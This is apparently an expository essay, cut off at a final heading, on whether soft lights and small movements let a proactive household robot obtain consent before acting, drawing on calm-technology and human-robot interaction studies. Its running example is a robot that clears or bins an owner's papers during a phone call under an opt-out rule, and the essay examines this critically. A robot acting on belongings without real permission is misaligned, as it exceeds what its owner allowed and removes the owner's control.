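# Unobtrusive signals and user consent in household robots

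## The problem of a robot that proposes before it acts

A proactive robot decides what to do without being asked. In a home, it might tidy a room or fetch a coat because its software predicts that somebody will want this. Such a robot needs some way of leaving the people around it in charge. One suggestion is that it should announce each action beforehand with a signal mild enough to ignore, such as a soft light or a small movement. It is unclear whether such signals can keep the robot from acting without its user's consent. Consent here means permission that makes an action acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the user.

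One case raises most of the difficulties. A mobile robot with an arm enters a kitchen where the owner is on a call and a mug and some loose papers lie on the table. The robot pulses a soft light. The owner keeps talking, and after a short wait the robot clears the table, either moving the papers to a shelf or, in a second version of the case, throwing them away.

The pulse of light is a *proposal*, meaning any signal that announces an action the robot plans to take. It is also a *peripheral cue*, a signal that people can perceive without focused attention and are free to ignore. Calm technology, a design tradition that tries to keep devices at the edge of attention, favours such cues. The robot could instead have used an *attention-demanding cue*, which is meant to interrupt, such as a spoken question, an alarm or a phone prompt that stays until the owner answers it. If the owner had looked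 up and said "leave those", that would have been an *override*, meaning anything a person does to stop, change or reverse the robot's action. Pressing a stop button halfway through or sending the robot back to the shelf for the papers would also be an override. If the papers went into the bin, the robot could retrieve them only until somebody emptied it.

### Why build a robot that does not wait for instructions

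Most robots still act on instructions, and the argument for changing this is mainly about the effort of giving them. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that instructing a general-purpose robot in every action does not scale. They point to earlier findings that assigning tasks to a robot is itself a burden, and that people would rather have a robot learn their habits by watching than instruct it constantly. They also cite studies of domestic work that describe the ideal helper as someone who sees what needs doing and does it unasked. That preference presumably assumes a helper who can judge which tasks to do without asking.

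Their paper sorts robot assistance into three levels by what the robot does not know. A robot's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, can draw on up to four things: the user's current goal $g_t$, the user's way of acting $\pi^h$, the current state of the surroundings $s_t$, and the history so far $\xi_{0:t-1}$. At the lowest level the robot has all four, and at each higher level it has one fewer.

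- **L0, reactive assistance:** $\pi^r(g_t, \pi^h, s_t, \xi_{0:t-1})$. The robot has everything. The owner has told it to put the mug in the dishwasher and the papers on the shelf, and the robot knows what the owner will be doing meanwhile. Patel and Chernova find knowledge this exact only in rigid settings such as factory production.
- **L1, collaborative proactive assistance:** the robot knows the goal but not how the user will go about it, which leaves $\pi^r(g_t, s_t, \xi_{0:t-1})$. The owner wants the table clear for dinner and is clearing it too, so the robot has to work out from past evenings which things the owner will pick up next.
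- **L2, unprompted proactive assistance:** $\pi^r(s_t, \xi_{0:t-1})$. Nobody has given the robot a goal. It has the room in front of it and a record of what the household usually does, and must infer the rest.

The kitchen robot works at L2. Patel and Chernova hold that only this level fully relieves people of the mental work of delegating, so they devote the rest of their paper to it. Permission also becomes a problem at this level. An owner who tells a robot to shelve the papers has normally permitted it to shelve them, while an owner who asks for a clear table has permitted something vaguer. At L2 the owner makes no request, so the robot has nothing from which to infer permission.

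General permission for a type of work covers only part of what a user would specify in a direct request. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a kitchen assistant watching a pot that is about to boil over, where the useful task arises before anyone has asked for it. The paper's system, ProAgent, uses one model to decide whether and when to step in and another to decide what to say or do. Both models work within a "standing context" that sets out the system's role, permissions and operating constraints, but not which event will call for action, what the action should be or when it should start. A household might have told its robot that tidying is part of the job, but the robot would still have to conclude for itself that these papers are clutter and that now is the time to tidy them.

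### What home robots do unprompted in 2026

Judging by their makers' descriptions, the robots that households can buy or order in 2026 fall well short of the one in the kitchen. Floor cleaners show the most initiative. Owners of iRobot's cleaners can schedule them to start by themselves at a fixed time or whenever the owner leaves home. ECOVACS (2025) advertised its DEEBOT X11 as "Smart Enough to Clean Without Being Asked" and said that its onboard assistant learns the household's habits and adapts the cleaning to them. ECOVACS claims that the newer X12 finds the most heavily used areas and cleans those first. ECOVACS (2026) says that the assistant in the X12S, which went on sale in September, helps owners create automated routines. These are marketing claims, and the initiative they describe is limited to when and where to clean a floor, which is the job the owner bought the robot to do.

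The Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with a folding arm, comes closer because it handles people's belongings. Roborock (2025) says it can put away socks, small towels, tissue papers and sandals weighing less than 300 grams. The arm is off by default. The owner has to activate it in the app, and can choose there which objects it may touch and where it should put them. After that, the robot needs no further approval. With the "Automatic Sorting" option on, it marks objects during its first pass and then comes back for them one at a time, as Vacuum Wars' *How to Activate and Use the Roborock Saros Z70 OmniGrip* explains. A copy of the user guide at Manuals.plus describes a similar setting under which the arm moves slippers, cloths and balls of paper out of the way "automatically". A crumpled note on the floor could easily pass for one of those balls of paper. The owner therefore decides once, in advance,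 though Roborock provides a stop button and a child lock as overrides.

Humanoids and other home robots with arms have wider abilities but, so far, less initiative. Owners of NEO, a humanoid sold by the American company 1X, give it a list of chores and a schedule. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), says that a button or spoken command will also start it folding laundry, organising shelves or tidying. 1X's product page, *NEO*, promises early owners only "basic autonomy", and its clearest example of unprompted action is the robot plugging itself in to charge. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes NEO as still at the pre-order stage and treats 1X's delivery dates as plans, not as evidence of widespread use. Isaac 1, a wheeled robot with arms from Weave Robotics, makes beds and clears clutter on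 demand, sometimes with a remote human operator finishing the job. New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* gives autumn 2026 as the target for first shipments. For an earlier version of Isaac, the company's Y Combinator profile, *Weave Robotics*, listed two triggers, a command from the user and an automation the user had programmed.

NEO already has the hardware for a soft light. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that rings at the robot's ears glow to show its battery level and where its attention is, and change colour while a remote operator is connected. These lights show the robot's current state, and none of the companies describes a light that announces a task the robot has chosen for itself. The kitchen example therefore goes beyond current products, though ProAgent and similar research systems are attempting it.

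### Interruption and unwanted action

Patel and Chernova supply a way of counting what a robot's initiative is worth. They compare the course of events with the robot, $\xi$, to the course $\xi'$ that would have followed had the person been alone. $\Delta V$ is the difference in the total value of the goals the person achieves, and $\Delta C$ is the difference in what the actions cost, chiefly in human effort. The robot's presence is worth

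$$\Delta V - \Delta C.$$

A robot saves its owner effort when it carries off a mug that the owner would otherwise have carried. If it shelves papers that the owner needs in ten minutes, it adds effort, because the owner has to find them and bring them back. Throwing the papers away is worse, because the owner has to redo the work on them. If the work can't be redone, a goal goes unmet and the owner also loses its value.

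Errors of this sort can create more work than the robot saves. Patel and Chernova found this with some earlier methods when they tested them against a simulated resident, a language model that adapted to whatever the robot did. The same methods had performed well against fixed records of human behaviour. A simulated resident may not behave like a real one, but the result is a reason for caution about trusting a robot's guess about a table. Robots can also fail at the physical task. Figure, another maker of humanoids, counted 56% of its trials of tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 unfamiliar homes as complete, according to Market Business News.

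The obvious remedy is for the robot to ask first, but questions also burden the owner. Patel and Chernova list the overhead of interacting with the robot among the burdens that a planner should learn to estimate. Even a robot that asks nothing and only drives around looking for people can wear them out. Lee, Atrash and colleagues, in *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, describe a feature of Amazon's household robot Astro that sent it to keep people company unprompted. One prototype searched room by room whenever it found itself alone, and the Amazon employees who had it at home called this disruptive and excessive. The team then limited the search to three rooms. A robot that asked about every mug would bring back the work its initiative was supposed to remove, because the owner would have to answer questions instead of giving instructions.

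When given a standing role, ProAgent produced 0.18 responses a minute, or about eleven an hour, that matched no moment the annotators had marked as calling for help. With a stated objective, the rate fell to 0.04 a minute, or two to three an hour. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right moments a system catches with the share of its interventions that are right, was 42.43% with a stated objective, the best of the systems that Yang and colleagues compared. A system can easily avoid stray responses by rarely helping. One rival produced fewer of them than ProAgent in the standing-role test, but it helped so rarely that its F1 score was 1.09%. These results all come from benchmark videos, and performance in a real home could be better or worse.

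Suppose a household robot has eleven mistaken ideas in an hour while its owner is on a call. Asking about each one aloud would ruin the call, and acting without asking would leave eleven things in the wrong place or in the bin. Peripheral cues, such as a soft pulse of light before each action, are attractive because they seem to give the owner a chance to say no with almost no interruption.

$\Delta V - \Delta C$ contains no term for permission, so it doesn't measure whether the owner has consented. If the owner was going to throw the papers away after the call, the robot has saved a trip to the bin and the result is positive. The owner could still reasonably object that this was not the robot's decision to make.

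### The argument for the soft light

Someone who thinks the pulse of light does secure consent needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. The robot signals before every action that nobody has asked for.
2. The user perceives the signal.
3. The user understands from it what the robot is about to do.
4. The user can answer in time, and a "no" stops the robot.
5. A user who has had that chance and stays silent agrees.

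Therefore the robot does nothing without the user's consent.

The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about its premises. A user who has perceived and understood the proposal, and can answer it, will say no, say yes or say nothing. A "no" rejects the proposal, and under the fifth premise the other two responses both count as agreement.

Engineers can do a good deal about some of these premises. They can write the first into the robot's software, and they can make the fourth more likely to hold by adding a longer wait or a button within reach. But they cannot make a person on a call notice a light, or be sure that someone who notices it will understand "I am about to throw these papers away" when a glow on the same robot might equally mean a low battery. The fifth premise is a different sort of claim because it concerns what silence means between a person and a machine, which depends on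 what consent requires.

The conclusion also covers everything the robot does unasked, so the premises about the user have to be true every time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the user perceives nine pulses in ten, understands nine in ten of those, and can answer in time for nine in ten of the ones understood. All three conditions then hold for $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of proposals. The other 27% are *missed proposals*, which the user did not perceive, did not understand or could not answer in time. Nine in ten may be too high for a user absorbed in a phone call.

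A robot that relies on hearing an objection cannot pick those cases out, because the owner keeps talking after the light pulses whether they have weighed the proposal and are content with it or never saw it. What the robot does next therefore depends on a rule that somebody has to choose separately from the signal. Under an *opt-out rule*, the robot treats silence as a yes and acts unless someone stops it. Under an *opt-in rule*, it treats silence as a no and acts only after a yes. The robot in the kitchen needs the fifth premise only because it follows the opt-out rule. Under that rule, an owner who missed the pulse comes off the call to find the papers gone. Under the opt-in rule, the robot would have left the papers on the table, but it would have left the dirty mug there too.

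## Signals designed to stay at the edge of attention

The idea behind the soft light is older than household robots. Weiser and Brown (1995), of Xerox PARC, called it calm technology. They use "periphery" for things that people are attuned to without explicitly attending to them. A driver normally thinks about the road or the passenger and not the engine, yet notices an odd engine noise at once, so the driver must have been hearing the engine all along. On their account, a calm technology moves easily from the edge of attention to the centre and back.

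One example of a signal at the edge of attention is the Dangling String, a work by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. She hung eight feet of plastic string from a small motor in the ceiling, in an unused corner of a hallway. The motor was wired to a network cable, so passing data made the string twitch. When the network was busy, the string whirled noisily. People in nearby offices could tell how heavy the traffic was without looking up from their work.

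Weiser and Brown also argue that the individual, not the environment, must control what moves between the edge and the centre of attention. In their phrase, a well-designed tool will "offer, but not demand". Someone who hovers beside an open-plan desk, for example, forces its occupant to respond, because ignoring them would be rude, whereas someone who peers through an office window for the third time gives a hint that the occupant can take or ignore.

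A signal at the edge of attention lets people control what they attend to, but not what a machine does next. The string had no effect on the network, so anyone who ignored it all afternoon lost very little and could still look up and see the current traffic. The kitchen robot's pulse of light, however, comes with a deadline, after which the robot clears the table.

That difference affects whether the light fits the definition of a peripheral cue, which says in part that people are free to ignore it. Under the opt-out rule, people have to watch for the light to keep their belongings, however soft it is, while under the opt-in rule they can safely ignore it. So whether people are free to ignore a cue depends on what the robot does if they ignore it, as well as on how bright the cue is.

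### From unnoticed changes to alarms

Signals take up attention by degrees, and designers of peripheral displays have a scale for this. Matthews, Dey and colleagues (2004), in *A toolkit for managing user attention in peripheral displays*, described software in which the designer gives each piece of incoming information a notification level. More important information gets a higher level and should take up more of the user's awareness, as the EQUIS Lab Wiki, a university research group's site, summarises the rule. There are five levels, from lowest to highest:

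- Ignore: the display makes no attempt to tell the user.
- Change blind: the display changes too gradually for the user to see it happening, though a later look will reveal the new state.
- Make aware: the user can notice the change while carrying on with something else.
- Interrupt: the change pulls the user away from the task.
- Demand action: the signal continues until the user does something about it.

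A proposal can't use the bottom two levels, because the owner would learn of it only by chance, perhaps after the papers had gone. The top two are attention-demanding cues. That leaves "make aware" as the only level at which a peripheral cue can announce an action. This level is hard to design for, because a pulse that suits a dim kitchen may be invisible in sunlight or behind the owner's back. *Communicating Change*, a blog post about notifications, advises designers to keep the level as low as the context allows to avoid annoying people. That is sensible for a phone update, but a designer who follows it for proposals will tend to set the level too low.

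The same type of cue can rank higher or lower on the scale depending on its speed, brightness, loudness and distance, as these examples for the kitchen robot show.

| Type of cue | Change blind | Make aware | Interrupt or demand action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A ring shifts colour over several minutes | One slow pulse | Rapid flashing in front of the owner |
| Small movement | The body turns very slowly towards the table | The arm lifts slightly and stops | The robot drives quickly up to the owner |
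| Short sound | A faint hum fades in | A single soft tone | Beeping that lasts until the owner answers |
| Floor projection | A pale outline slowly appears by the table | The robot's planned path appears nearby | A bright path sweeps across the owner's feet |
| Gaze | The head drifts towards the papers | The head turns to the papers | The robot stares at the owner from close up |

The types also differ in how much they can convey. A pulse or a tone can signal that something is about to happen, but by itself it doesn't identify the object. Gaze can pick out the papers, and a projection can show where the robot plans to drive, but neither makes it obvious whether the papers are going to the shelf or the bin. Sound can reach somebody who is facing the other way, though an owner on a call is already listening to something else.

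*A Design Space for Peripheral Interaction* (Wu and Yang, 2026) reviews 188 studies of cues like these, including 43 read closely. One of its rules is that a cue which is always present should carry very little information, as little as one bit, and give its meaning only when the user asks. This suits the Dangling String, but a robot's proposal contains more information. If the robot could do any of four things with each of eight objects on the table, it would need five bits to distinguish the 32 possible proposals. A one-bit cue could still work if it made the owner look up to get the rest.

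Wu and Yang sorted the 188 studies by where the cue appears and by whether it requires background awareness, a glance or full focus. They put 114 in the group for background cues in the surroundings, but only one in the group for cues in the surroundings that require a glance. The pulse in the kitchen probably belongs in that second group, since the owner has to look over briefly and understand it. Wu and Yang sorted the studies from titles and abstracts alone, so a few may be in the wrong group, but designers of household robots clearly can't borrow much from existing research on cues of this second kind.

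Replying must also take little effort. Wu and Yang found that designs which stay at the edge of attention usually need no input or a single step, whereas longer exchanges take more of people's attention. An owner on a call might raise a hand to stop the robot but won't open a menu. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), six people with disabilities imagined a robot that would help them eat in restaurants. The paper concludes that such a robot should have unobtrusive outputs but accept several kinds of input. The same combination would suit a robot that makes proposals, because a proposal should be easy to answer even when the signal is quiet.

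### Calm technology as advice for household robots

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2026), in *Equanimity in HRI*, apply calm technology to robots in the home, using eight principles from the writer Amber Case. They recommend ambient notifications, subtle visual cues and background processes that draw the user's attention only when the user has to step in or is already attending to the robot. A light on the robot's head could show that it is still processing a request. Lights, a path projected on the floor or the direction of the robot's gaze could show where it is heading, so people needn't worry about being in its way. A cheerful melody could mark the end of a task, and a sad tone could mean the robot needs help.

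They do not want critical alerts to be unobtrusive. A warning about a gas leak or an electrical fault must come immediately, and the user should not be able to override it. They want important warnings to reach several senses at once, as a smoke detector does with sound and light. Users can adjust less serious notices, such as reminders to switch off the lights.

An action is therefore exempt only if it endangers the household. Throwing away the owner's papers endangers nobody, so a robot designed on this advice would presumably announce it softly, even though the owner may never get the papers back. It would be natural to also exempt actions that the robot can't undo.

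Most of the cues that Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya describe also differ from a proposal in purpose, because they are meant to reassure. A projected path is successful when people stop thinking about where the robot is going, whereas an owner who receives a proposal has to think about the robot at least long enough to find out whether they object. Read literally, the advice about background processes might even remove the proposal, because under the opt-out rule the robot never strictly needs the owner to step in.

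Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya report no experiments and say their approach needs rigorous experimental validation. They propose testing each principle separately in short studies before long ones in people's homes. They also point out that in most research on making robots understandable, one person in a laboratory gives the robot their full attention. They call for studies in which people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks, as an owner on a phone call does.

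### What people made of the signals

In the largest of the recent studies, *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) examined how a robot should show that its camera, microphone or internet connection is off. They ran three focus groups with 22 people in all and distilled the ideas into 86 signals. Of these, 53 only inform the user, for example with a light or a hand gesture. The other 33 also physically prevent the recording or connection, for example by having the robot cover its own camera.

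The researchers then surveyed 1,720 people online. Each person read a description of one signal, and 20 people rated each signal. They used 100-point scales to rate how well the signal protected their privacy, how much they trusted it, how noticeable, understandable and disturbing it seemed, and whether they would want it on their own robot.

Most signals did about equally well, with 80 of the 86 falling into a single cluster. But eight of the ten best signals used physical prevention, and the three rated best for privacy were covering the camera, detaching the microphone and pulling out the microphone's cable. The other two in the top ten were purely informative gestures. No lights made the top ten, possibly because, as a focus-group participant had said, believing a light takes "some trust in the company" behind it. Opinions varied widely. For an average signal, the middle half of the privacy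 ratings covered about 50 of the 100 points.

These results apply only by analogy, because a signal about a microphone isn't a proposal. They suggest that people may prefer a robot that can't do the unwanted thing to one that only tells them about it, which would favour a robot that stays still until someone agrees. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would notice a signal. Participants rated a sentence and never saw a robot, and reading about a gesture doesn't test whether someone would notice it.

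Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, did put people in a room with a robot. Their 30 participants walked towards one of four goals to hand over an object, with three obstacles in between, while a wheeled robot with a humanoid torso came to meet them. Everyone did four trials with each of three behaviours. In the reactive condition, the robot drove to where the person was. In the anticipatory condition, it drove to where it predicted the person would be over the next 2.5 seconds. In the proactive condition, it also used its own movement to suggest a goal that was closer to it, by steering for the point

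$$x = \gamma\,p_{\text{near}} + (1-\gamma)\,\hat{p}_{\text{person}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{near}}$ is the position of the goal nearest the robot, and $\hat{p}_{\text{person}}$ is the position of the goal the person seems to be heading for. The weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the software computes it from the directions of the two goals relative to the line between person and robot. The robot heads for its own preferred goal when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and gives way when $\gamma$ is close to 0. If the person kept heading for a different goal, the robot could slow down and ask aloud which one they wanted.

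Bo and colleagues analysed the proactive trials that involved the two goals nearer the robot. In 54% of them, the person set off for a farther goal and then switched to the robot's choice without the robot speaking. In 30%, the robot changed course and went to the person's goal, and in 16% it resorted to the spoken question. Participants said that the proactive robot influenced their decisions more than the other two did, and rated it higher for proposing good solutions. Its trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average, but participants did not rate its speed lower. One participant first thought that the robot was going to the wrong place and only later realised that it was guiding them.

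So a movement can work as a proposal, at least under favourable conditions. These participants had nothing to do except walk around a room with the robot. A handover also needs two parties, so the robot could read an answer from the person's path whether or not they intended one. If they kept walking, the robot gave way or asked. An owner who keeps talking on the phone gives the robot no comparable answer, and the robot doesn't need the owner's help to clear a table. The 54% figure is also open to question, because Bo and colleagues treat a change of goal as evidence that people understood the robot's intention, but people may also step aside for a machine because that is easier than keeping to their own path.

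Robotic furniture gives designers a bigger object to signal with. In *Eliciting Understandable Architectonic Gestures for Robotic Furniture through Co-Design Improvisation* (2025), Nguyen, Leusmann and colleagues asked 15 experts, including animators, choreographers, architects and roboticists, to invent movements for a wheeled office partition 2.1 metres across its longer side. The movements had to convey six messages, one of which was that the partition was about to move to block the glare on somebody's desk. The experts and a researcher pushed the partition by hand with its motors off. The researchers sorted the results into 20 strategies. Some pointed in a direction, some copied human gestures such as waving, and some relied on how the partition changed the room.

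One strategy comes close to a proposal with a veto window. The partition moves halfway to its new position, pauses so that the occupant can see the benefit, and then continues. The half-finished move shows the occupant what is coming far better than a light could, but the design is still opt-out because the partition continues by default. When the signal was meant to suggest that the occupant move, some experts chose the opposite default and had the partition return to its place if the occupant stayed put.

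The experts saw a trade-off between how intrusive a movement is and how easily people understand it. Waving attracts attention but doesn't show where the partition is going, while pointing does both but is more intrusive. Some experts expected newcomers to need a training session or a handbook. Nguyen and colleagues did not try the movements with ordinary office workers, so the experts' judgements about what people would understand are untested.

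### A quiet action gives no warning

Researchers also use the word "unobtrusive" for physical help, as distinct from signals. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Use AI To Turn Everyday Objects Into Proactive Assistants* describes mugs, plates and utensils that move across a table on small wheeled platforms. A ceiling camera tracks the objects, software turns the scene into a written description, and a language model infers what the person is trying to do and which movement would help. The system then sends that movement to the object. For example, a stapler slides over to a waiting hand, or a knife moves out of the way before somebody leans on the counter. The work was part of a 2025 conference on user interfaces.

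Alexandra Ion, who leads the laboratory, says the team classes this as unobtrusive "because the user does not ask the objects to perform any tasks". The objects sense a need and act on it. The help itself is unobtrusive, and the description includes no earlier signal giving the person a chance to refuse. This hardly matters for a stapler, because anyone who doesn't want it can push it back. But the description would also fit a robot that silently put its owner's papers in the bin while the owner was on the phone.

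A robot can give a quiet signal before a noisy action, or a noisy signal before a quiet one. A vacuum cleaner could flash softly before it starts up loudly, and a robot could ask permission aloud and then work in silence. Quiet action is, if anything, a disadvantage for consent, because an owner can hear a noisy robot in time to object, while a silent one may finish before anyone notices.

### Why a calm cue is easy to miss

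A calm cue does not interrupt what people are doing, so they can easily miss it. Wu and Yang found this tension between detectability and disruptiveness in phone notifications, ambient objects and augmented-reality displays. A designer can make a light brighter or add a tone, but the harder a cue is to miss, the more it resembles an alarm. Alarms can fail too, and Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya point to hospitals, where nurses and doctors hear so many that they may come to ignore critical ones.

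Wu and Yang advise starting with a subtle cue and strengthening it only if the situation persists or the risk rises. The kitchen robot might pulse once, then pulse more brightly, then speak. But an owner who saw the first pulse and didn't mind would be as silent as one who missed it, so the robot would escalate for both, and most of the calm would be lost.

The robot could instead wait until the owner looks at it. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya similarly suggest that information can surface once the user is already attending to the robot, and one of Nguyen and colleagues' experts wanted the partition to signal its availability only while somebody was looking at it. Waiting makes a soft cue more likely to be noticed without making it louder, but it also delays the message. That is acceptable for the papers, which can wait until the call is over, but not for a pot that is about to boil over. An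 owner who glances towards the robot during the call may also still be thinking about the conversation.

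## Whether busy people notice and understand such signals

An owner's silence can count as agreement to a proposal only if the owner noticed the signal and understood it. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) divides people's reactions to a robot's cue into three steps. The person perceives the cue, understands it as the sender intended, and then chooses what to do. *Compliance* is a deliberate decision to do what the cue asks. *Reactance* is the urge to win back a freedom that the cue seems to threaten, and it can lead people to do the opposite on purpose. Boos and colleagues don't count it as compliance when someone happens to do what the cue asked without having perceived or understood it.

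The share of people who comply is therefore a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{comply}) = P(\text{perceive}) \times P(\text{understand} \mid \text{perceive}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{perceive, understand}).$$

Boos and colleagues illustrate this with figures from two earlier experiments about a robot that wants to go first through a narrow passage. In one experiment, 97% of people noticed the robot's cue, and all of them understood it. In the other, 24% would give way if the robot's task was as urgent as their own, and 73% would if it was slightly more urgent. Multiplying these by 97% gives overall compliance of about 23% and 71%. In this example, almost all the non-compliance comes from people who understand the cue but don't give way. However, people who have to get past a robot have a reason to watch it, while somebody on a phone call may not notice the cue.

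Boos and colleagues expect about half of the people who miss a cue to act in line with it anyway, and the rest to act against it. That may be reasonable for a request to step aside, but under the opt-out rule everyone who misses a proposal goes along with it by default. A designer who judged the soft light by how rarely people objected would therefore rate it perfect even if nobody saw it.

### Looking without seeing

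*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked among the players for about five seconds. Of 192 observers, 46% did not notice. Just over a third of those who only had to count passes missed the woman or gorilla, compared with more than half of those who had to count bounced and aerial passes separately.

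These percentages don't apply directly to a robot in a kitchen. The observers had no reason to expect a gorilla, whereas an owner knows that the robot sometimes pulses its light. The counting task also required watching, while a phone call mainly requires listening. But the effect of the harder count suggests that an owner who would easily notice the light during small talk might miss it during a difficult negotiation.

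*Change blindness* is the failure to notice that a scene has changed. It often happens when people blink or look away at the moment of change and miss the movement that would normally catch their eye. An owner who turns to the window while the robot raises its arm may turn back and see nothing unusual. Change blindness can also delay an override after the robot has acted, since the owner might not realise for hours that a sheet of paper has gone from a cluttered table.

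*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. If a robot with ProAgent's error rate pulsed its light before eleven trivial actions an hour, its owner would have good reason to stop looking and might then miss the pulse about the papers.

### How often busy people missed a robot

An experiment with a robot waiter is fairly close to the case of the owner on a call. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025), 24 people played a typing game on their phones while Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen, delivered cups to them. In one round the robot drove up with a cup, stood there silently for ten seconds and left. Of the 24 people, 19 had not noticed it arrive, according to interviews afterwards. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%.

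The robot was easy to notice in some ways, because the researchers had told participants that it would come once in each round, after 45 seconds, and a whole robot is easier to see than a pulse of light. But it gave no deliberate signal in that round, and Nukala and colleagues acknowledge that the typing game penalises every glance away, whereas a person on the phone can usually look around the room.

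Participants also could not refuse the delivery, so the experiment tests whether people noticed and understood the robot, but not whether they would have objected in time. In another round, Temi played a distinctive sound from the film *WALL-E* when it arrived. Nukala and colleagues report that this got people's attention, but they give no count to compare with the 19.

The earlier illustration, in which 73% of proposals got through, assumed that people notice nine in ten of the light's pulses. If they noticed the light only as often as participants noticed the silent waiter (5 times in 24), only about 17% of proposals would get through.

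Passers-by on a university campus paid even less attention to a robot in difficulty. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a machine that resembled a delivery robot and placed it at three locations for 15.5 hours in total. Hidden operators drove it up to a puddle full of leaves, where it stopped as if unsure whether to go on. A pair of lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read about the problem. The researchers avoided spoken requests because they wanted people to feel free to ignore the robot.

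Most people walked past without noticing it. Roughly 13,000 people went by, based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, and an individual or a group stopped to help on 29 occasions. Yu and colleagues later added a waving flag, which attracted little extra attention, and then a two-note beep. The beep made more people look, including some who had been absorbed in their phones, but it did not significantly increase the number who got involved. An owner has far more reason to notice a household robot than a pedestrian has to notice a stranger's, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often an owner would miss a light. They do suggest that a cue can draw a glance without prompting any further response.

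Unlike the pedestrians, the office workers in *Manifesting Architectural Subspaces with Two Mobile Robotic Partitions* (Balci, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had a chance to learn what the robots' signals meant. Nine groups of three worked in a small room with two wheeled partitions, each just over two metres tall, which a hidden researcher controlled. When one person started an online meeting, one partition marked out a separate space and the other swayed to and fro to suggest that the person move there. The researchers had shown everyone the movements at the start of the session and explained the purpose of the swaying.

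In three groups, participants did not notice the swaying. One of them said they had been talking to the researcher at the other end of the meeting, which is the closest parallel to the owner on a call. In four groups, participants failed to recognise the signal, and one said they had already forgotten that they were supposed to move. The sessions lasted only about 75 minutes, whereas a household robot's owner might need to remember the meaning of a rarely used signal for months. Balci and colleagues report these failures by group, and some groups may have had both, so the numbers don't give a miss rate for individuals.

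Seven of the nine groups also found the swaying distracting. It disturbed colleagues who were trying to concentrate, and one of them wanted to tell the person in the meeting what the partition's movement meant. A signal can therefore disturb other people even when the person it is meant for misses it.

### Noticing a signal without knowing what it proposes

An owner can notice the light without knowing what they would be objecting to. Nukala and colleagues tested understanding separately from noticing. In the second part of their experiment, Temi brought two cups, only one of which was for the participant, and always played its sound first to get attention. It then indicated the right cup with a picture on its screen, a spoken instruction, a small movement, or all three at once. The movement was a slight bow and a turn that brought the right cup closer to the participant.

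With the movement alone, 11 of the 24 participants took the right one of two cups, about as many as would by guessing. With all the cues together, 23 did. Participants often missed the small movements even though the sound had just played, and those who saw where the cup ended up did not always take its position as a hint. So the sound made people aware of the robot but did not make its gestures clearer.

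Nukala and colleagues conclude that speech is better for getting attention and a screen is better for explaining what the robot intends, but their ratings don't clearly support the claim about screens. When participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood the robot's goals, speech averaged 4.12 and the screen 3.67. The screen's practical advantage was that people could read it when it suited them, whereas they had to remember a spoken instruction until they were ready to act. A proposal that stays visible gives a busy owner a second chance to understand it, provided the robot waits long enough.

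The campus robot's signals were similarly hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and then walked on, and nine of them had not realised that it needed help. Some interviewees took the waving flag for a greeting, and some took the beep for a warning not to bump into the robot. People who did engage often had not understood the signals either. Twelve of them said the flag or the beep had caught their attention, but nine of the twelve had not taken either as a request for help and found out what was wrong by looking through the lenses.

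The details were clear enough to people who read them, but very few passers-by did. An owner on a call would have a similar problem if the robot's light were a one-bit cue that meant only "look at my screen", because they would have to interrupt the conversation to find out whether the robot's proposal concerned a dirty mug or their papers.

Some researchers measure noticing and understanding together, which makes their results harder to use. In *Out of my way!*, Friedman, Goedicke and colleagues sent a remotely driven robot through office parties attended by 25 participants. When someone blocked its path, the robot either waited or signalled them to move with a puff of air from a fan, sometimes adding a written request and a sound resembling "excuse me". The researchers recommend combining several kinds of signal. But they counted an encounter as a failure if the person had not moved after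 five minutes, whether the robot had failed to get their attention or they had not understood that they should move.

A designer needs to know whether people failed to notice a cue or failed to understand it, because the remedies differ. For a missed cue, Boos and colleagues advise adding a second type of signal before making the original one more intense. For a cue that is noticed but not understood, they advise adding an explanation. They also recommend signaling through a sense that the person isn't already using, for example by playing a sound for someone who is reading.

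This advice is difficult to follow when the owner is on a call. A light doesn't compete with the conversation, but it can't explain much, so the owner may notice it without understanding what the robot proposes. Spoken or written words can explain the proposal, but they draw on the verbal processing that the owner needs for the call, so the owner may have to stop listening to the caller to understand them.

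People who notice and understand a signal may still not act on it. Balci and colleagues also used the partitions to start and end face-to-face meetings. When the partitions opened to suggest that a meeting was over, participants in six of 18 meetings carried on until they had finished, and one told a colleague that the partitions seemed to want them to stop. On the campus, nine of the 21 people who walked away had understood that the robot needed help. Five of them left it alone because it was somebody else's property, and three felt unqualified to help. These nine people would have looked the same to the robot as the nine who had no idea that it needed help. In neither study did people's inaction mean that they approved of what the robot was doing.

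### Steering round a robot is easier than judging a proposal

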